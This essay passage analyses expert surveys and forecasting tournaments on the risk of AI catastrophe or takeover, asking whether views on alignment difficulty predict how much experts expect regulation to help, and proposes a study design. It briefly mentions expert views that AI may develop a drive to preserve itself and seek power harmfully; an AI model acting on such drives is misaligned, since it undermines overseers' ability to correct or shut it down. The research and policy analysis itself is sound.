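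A few people have published both their views on alignment and their estimates of what policies would achieve. Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover under plans with very different amounts of safety work, and Christiano explained what he expected from scaling policies. But people who volunteer such estimates have usually thought about how their beliefs fit together, and many of them know each other. Their writing can therefore show that a combination of views is coherent, but it can't be used to estimate how many experts hold that combination.

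### Surveys about what would go wrong

In May 2021, about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI received a two-question survey, and 44 answered. They estimated the chance that each of two causes would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median estimate was 20% for humanity doing too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

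For the question about research, respondents made a comparison with a world that put in a huge effort, such as 10,000 well-coordinated researchers working for 200 years before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI). That is two million person-years, about seven times the highest total implied by the essay that measured alignment work in person-years. Respondents who gave a lower answer to this question than to the one about misalignment often thought that some of the danger would remain even after this much research.

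The respondents' comments show why that gap doesn't reveal what they would expect from a mandate. One person who answered 26% and 66% explained that a developer might apply a known solution badly or not at all, that a developer who did the extra work alignment requires might lose to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible. A mandate could help with the first two problems but not the third. With the fractions from the worked example, it would remove 20 of the 40 points in the gap if they all came from skipped safety measures, but only 2 if they all came from unsolved alignment.

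Another respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilisation willing to pause everything for such a research project could remove most of the risk from AI. This remark comes close to pairing a view of alignment with an estimate for a moratorium, but it comes from one person and concerns an imaginary world.

The survey also recorded whether people did technical or strategy research. Among respondents from four research organisations, 10 of the 15 technical researchers put the chance of disaster from too little research above 10%, compared with one of the four who worked only on strategy. Four people are too few to show that the two groups differ, but a larger study would need to check whether they do.

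Another survey asked researchers which scenario they would blame if AI led to an existential catastrophe, and its designers deliberately left out questions about interventions. They counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including those that happened because people used AI too little. A mandate that slowed AI might prevent other catastrophes but make that kind more likely, so even a complete breakdown of the answers by scenario would not show the mandate's effect.

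*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to connecting a belief about control with a view on policy. The survey went to 1,090 people, and the 111 AI experts who responded fell into two clusters. Those in one saw AI as a controllable tool, tended to think others overstated catastrophic risks, and preferred to build AGI sooner. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

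Participants rated their agreement with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. This is what we would expect if people who doubt that AI can be controlled favour a moratorium. But a person's wish to delay AGI doesn't tell us what they think a delay would achieve, and someone might oppose AGI because of its effect on jobs or human dignity.

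A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem, or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it. If a survey asked them how many years of work alignment would take, many would guess, and there would be little reason to expect their guesses to predict their other beliefs.

### Twenty-two people look for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks debating the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10%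 to 0.12%.

The worried group's best cruxes tended to concern alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. People worried about AI therefore seem to treat alignment as something that could change their minds about the danger, but this doesn't show that it would change their minds about a law.

The reasons people gave for changing their forecasts provide some evidence about laws. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, and that three of the six cited policy responses. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown or halt in research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt regulation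 that meaningfully reduced the risk.

The person who started at 60% credited a slowdown, and the one who started at 21% credited regulation. This would fit the claim if the more worried of the two also thought alignment was harder, but neither said in their comments how hard they thought it was. The second person's 3-point fall also doesn't show how effective they thought regulation would be. It would imply a policy effect of 5 points if the chance of good regulation had risen from zero to 60%, but 10 points if it had risen to only 30%.

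### How the Institute scores a crux

The Institute scores a possible crux by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's forecast. Let U be the catastrophe and c the event that might change someone's mind. The score, called the value of information, is

P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where P(U|c) is the probability of catastrophe if the event happens, and D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

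D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To make the scores easier to compare, the Forecasting Research Institute divides each by the highest score possible for that person, which is the score for learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For example, suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7%. A question about whether the event will happen scores about 5% of the maximum. If the event wouldn't change the forecast, the question scores zero, even if the event is serious. One participant in the Institute's published, anonymised data put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people.

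*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this score to compare questions, some from interviews with AI experts and others popular on forecasting websites. Eleven worried experts each rated a few questions, and eight sceptical superforecasters rated nearly all of them. The paper defined catastrophe more narrowly, as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. These are the questions closest to alignment, racing and regulation.

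| Event | Experts' score | Experts' risk if it happens | Superforecasters' score | Superforecasters' risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 14.7% | 1.5 times as high | 0.37% | 0.8 times as high |
| Heavy investment in AI, very difficult alignment and too little political attention by 2070 | 10.2% | 4.2 times as high | 0.54% | 1.3 times as high |
| An AI arms race, or heavy private investment with no dominant company, by 2030 | 0.37% | 1.1 times as high | 0.26% | unchanged |
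| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment | – | – | 0.28% | – |
| Restrictions on computing power | – | – | 0.13% | – |

For the experts, alignment questions scored far higher than the one about racing. The racing question scored low because the event would have raised their estimates only a little, even though they gave it a 38% chance. But only four experts answered the racing question and six answered the one about aligned AGI, and none of the differences between average scores was statistically significant. The racing question also had an earlier deadline, and the experts generally found later events more informative.

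The question in the second row combines difficult alignment with political neglect, and the experts thought this combination would make catastrophe about four times as likely. They may have thought neglect was especially dangerous when alignment was difficult, or that difficult alignment would be about as dangerous even with the government's full attention. A researcher would need to ask about each combination separately to know which they meant.

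Superforecasters gave restrictions on computing power a very low score, but a policy can score low because a forecaster thinks it is unlikely, even if they think it would work. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks a moratorium would reduce it by 15 percentage points. A question about whether the moratorium will happen scores 3.6% if the forecaster gives it a 50% chance, but less than 0.4% if they give it a 2% chance. The score is useful for deciding which events to watch, but it is a poor measure of policy effect because the most effective policy may also be the least likely.

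One unusual answer can also determine a score in such a small group. The superforecasters' top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut many people out of something important, such as voting or their bank accounts. Its average score was 3.55%, but one person's score was 25%, and without that person the average would have been about 0.5%.

Alignment's high scores are for its importance to total risk, but the claim depends on alignment being a crux for the policy's effect. Someone who learned that alignment was much harder than expected might raise their estimate of the risk without a mandate from 20% to 30%, and of the risk with one from 17% to 27%. Alignment would then be an important crux for total risk but not for the mandate's absolute effect, which would stay at 3 percentage points. The relative effect would fall from 15% to 10%.

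### When the baseline already includes a law

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, and at 2% if it was slow. Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would become so large, because they expected warning events to lead to protective mandates first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

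These forecasters' risk estimates already account for some of the benefit of future laws, which makes the policy effects they report hard to compare. Suppose two experts both believe the risk is 20% without a licensing law and 12% with it. One thinks the law has a 75% chance of passing and so forecasts a 14% risk overall. The other thinks it has a 10% chance and forecasts 19.2%. If a researcher asks how far the law would lower their current forecasts, the first will say 2 percentage points and the second 7.2, even though they agree that the law would reduce the risk by 8 points.

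This could hide the relationship the claim predicts. Someone who expects engineers to solve alignment may also expect governments to respond sensibly to warnings. If their baseline includes that response, they would report a small effect for a law they consider very effective. Forecasters can also include voluntary measures in their baselines. In the same survey, some respondents who expected governments to restrict AI releases late or never argued that restraint by companies would replace state action.

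### Other explanations for a correlation

If a survey found that people who thought alignment was very hard expected little from mandates, general pessimism might explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, one worried participant wrote that alignment looked really hard and that "civilizational coordination also looks hard". A sceptic thought AI experts underestimated both how many safeguards there would be and how much good an imperfect safeguard could do. For these two people, beliefs about alignment and beliefs about institutions are linked, so either could explain what they expect from a law.

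The Institute found that the two groups disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. They also had different starting points, unrelated to any particular law. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that disappeared after a more intelligent one arrived. Someone persuaded by the comparison with those species could easily be pessimistic about both engineers and regulators.

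An expert's profession could also produce the correlation. When Field asked whether people overstated catastrophic risks from AI, academics averaged 3.27 out of 5, industry staff 3.57, and safety researchers, of whom there were only about ten, 1.57. People who expect laws to work may be more likely to go into policy, and people who think the technical problem is urgent may be more likely to work on that. Suppose every technical researcher expected a mandate to remove 15% of the risk and every policy researcher expected 35%, whatever they individually thought about alignment. If the technical researchers also thought alignment was harder on average, a survey of both groups would show the predicted correlation, but there would be no correlation within either profession.

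People may also take both views from their colleagues and friends. In the Institute's study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Peers who change their minds may have seen important new evidence, so following them can be reasonable. But a survey of a hundred members of a few close communities would provide much less evidence than a survey of a hundred people who had formed their views independently.

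Policy preferences could also influence beliefs about alignment. A person who already wants to halt AI development has a reason to find alignment hopeless, because that makes lesser measures look pointless. A person who dislikes regulation may prefer to think that engineers will solve the problem during ordinary product development. Someone whose job is to design licensing rules may find it easier to worry about misuse and careless companies than about a danger that no licence can address. Each could give a logical argument from the cause of the risk to the policy, despite having started with the policy.

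### A study that could tell them apart

To test the claim, a researcher could start by giving every expert the same written descriptions of policies. One might be an American law that took effect in January 2028, covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and let a well-funded regulator block a model until it passed specified tests. Another might be a ten-year halt that the United States and China verified together. Each description would include how far the policy bound developers in other countries. The experts would estimate the risk under each policy and the risk without either, so that their forecasts of what Congress will do would not affect their answers.

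The experts would also divide the risk into unsolved alignment, skipped safety measures and misuse, and estimate what fraction of each part the mandate would remove. This allows comparisons within each person's answers. Someone who distrusts regulators should give low fractions for all three causes. If the claim is right, the same person should expect the mandate to remove a much smaller fraction of the risk from unsolved alignment than of the other two parts. Average fractions of 8%, 45% and 40%, in that order, would support the claim, while 35%, 38% and 36% would count heavily against it. With the second set of averages, how experts divided the risk would hardly affect how much they expected the mandate to reduce it, and the 2026 Delphi averages suggest roughly the same thing.

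The researcher should ask for the total effect before asking for the parts. Otherwise, an expert could calculate the total by multiplying the three fractions they had just given, and a match between the total and the parts would be evidence only of correct arithmetic.

Alignment difficulty needs its own question, since two people who blame unsolved alignment equally may disagree about how long it would take to solve. Experts could estimate the chance that three, five, ten or fifty years of safety work would be enough. Suppose an expert says 30% for three years and 50% for five. Under the threshold model, a law that extended the time from three years to five would prevent about 29% of alignment failures. If the expert said the law would prevent only 5%, their written explanation might show why. Perhaps they think companies would waste the extra time.

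The researcher would then ask the experts to assume that alignment had been solved and to estimate the mandate's effect again. The assumption has to be specific, for example that a reliable method is now public, any leading company can use it, and using it delays a model by six months. Companies in a hurry might still skip the method, so some of the risk from unsolved alignment would remain as risk from skipped safety measures.

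In the earlier worked example, the expert who blamed unsolved alignment for 16 of the 20 percentage points of risk expected the mandate to remove 13% of the total, and the expert who blamed haste and misuse expected it to remove 41%. Suppose both now assume alignment is solved, and that this eliminates three-quarters of the risk they attributed to unsolved alignment and turns the rest into skipped-safety risk. The first expert's total risk is now 8%, of which the mandate removes 48%. The second expert's is 18.5%, of which it removes 45%. Their estimates of the mandate's relative effect now differ by 3 percentage points instead of 28.

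Other people might also answer 13% at the start, for different reasons. The table shows how the study could tell these people apart. All the figures are invented.

| Reason for expecting little from a mandate | Reduction from the law the expert first imagined | Reduction from the written law | Reduction from the written law if alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to align the system | 13% | 13% | 48% |
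| Regulators are incompetent | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| The expert had imagined a weaker law | 13% | 41% | 41% |

The claim would be doubtful if most people with low estimates resembled the expert who distrusts regulators, or if experts who blamed unsolved alignment expected a large effect from the written law, perhaps because they thought companies would use the extra time well.

Participants may guess from such a specific assumption what the researcher hopes to find. To reduce this problem, the researcher could ask half of the experts to assume a solution to alignment and the other half to assume something irrelevant, such as cheaper computer chips. Asking about an unrelated rule, such as one to prevent leaks from biology laboratories, would help measure each expert's general faith in regulation. The researcher would also record each expert's profession and compare experts who do the same kind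 of work.

None of this would rule out the possibility that experts choose their view of alignment to suit a policy, but an experiment could. It could use a technique from Field's survey, in which participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the statements again. A new study could give half of the experts a true account of an alignment method that worked and the other half a true account of one that failed. If those who read about the success thought alignment was easier and then expected more from the mandate, their view of alignment would probably be influencing their policy estimate. If they changed their view of alignment but not their estimate, the claim would lose much of its support.

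### Conditional forecasts are not policy effects

The wording of such a study matters because people can take "if this law passes" as evidence about what kind of world they are in. For example, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk by about a fifth when asked to assume that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters took this assumption as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

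Suppose a forecaster starts with an extinction risk of 0.25%. In 90% of the worlds without aligned AGI, nobody has built AGI, and the risk is 0.05%. In the other 10%, AGI exists but isn't aligned, and the risk is 1.5%. The average across these worlds is about 0.2%, below the starting 0.25%. The conditional forecast therefore makes a lack of alignment look reassuring, even though the forecaster thinks unaligned AGI would make extinction six times as likely.

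Similar reasoning could create a false correlation between views of alignment and views of a law. Suppose two experts agree that a law would lower the risk by 4 percentage points in any circumstances. They also agree that an alarming AI incident has a 30% chance of happening, and that the law has a 60% chance of passing after an incident and a 10% chance otherwise. Without the law, both put the risk at 15% if no incident happens. After an incident, the expert who thinks alignment is easy would raise this to 16%, expecting engineers to fix the fault. The expert who thinks it is hard would raise it to 30%, taking the incident as a sign that existing methods were failing.

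The two experts agree exactly about what the law would do, but their conditional forecasts suggest opposite effects. The optimist's forecasts are 15.2% if the law doesn't pass and 11.7% if it does, so the law appears to lower the risk by about 3.4 points. The pessimist's are 17.4% and 21.8%, so it appears to raise the risk by 4.4 points. A researcher who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that pessimism about alignment made people expect less from mandates.

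The study should therefore ask the experts to imagine that the law takes effect on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to AI, and that nothing else changes before then. This scenario is strange, but it is closer to what a legislator needs to know. The Institute's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress need the same caution. Experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely, but a law that slowed AI might not reduce the risk fivefold, because a world where progress is slow for technical reasons may differ from one where a government slows it.

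### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate and no accepted theory from which to derive one. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover questions that resolve within two years, and that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate. Many of their own forecasters at first gave answers that broke the rules of probability.

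The forecasts were also unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, although the other five people in the later survey hadn't changed their minds. Events during those months may have justified the increases, or the forecasters may have found new reasons for concern while working through detailed scenarios.

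An estimate of a policy's effect is even harder to check than an estimate of total risk. If a law passes, nobody can observe the world in which it didn't, so a forecaster who estimated an effect of 8 points will never find out whether the right answer was 2. Good results on short-term questions might show that someone is a careful forecaster, but they would be indirect evidence of skill at estimating policy effects.

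CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability may be the wrong way to express it. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and reporting both figures is more informative than choosing a number between them. An expert could likewise say a mandate would remove 5% to 40% of the risk. If another expert said 30% to 50%, their ranges would overlap, and it wouldn't be clear that they disagreed.

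The objection matters less for testing the claim than for using the numbers in policy. The claim is about what experts believe, so a study could confirm it even if every forecast turned out to be wrong. But the answers have to be stable enough to represent beliefs. If half of the variation in each measure were random noise, a true correlation of 0.6 between views of alignment and policy estimates would appear as 0.3. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With the 22 people in the Institute's debate, the measured correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 for the same chance of detection. Asking the same experts again a few months later would show how much noise there was.

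Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is more serious for legislators. An estimate that a licence would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points should not go into a cost-benefit analysis as if it were a measurement. But a legislator who rejects the number still has to decide whether the licence would help. That depends on whether a test could detect a dangerous system, whether the developer could then repair it, and whether a rival would release a similar one first. Experts can argue about each of these questions, and sometimes collect evidence on them, without agreeing on any probability of extinction.
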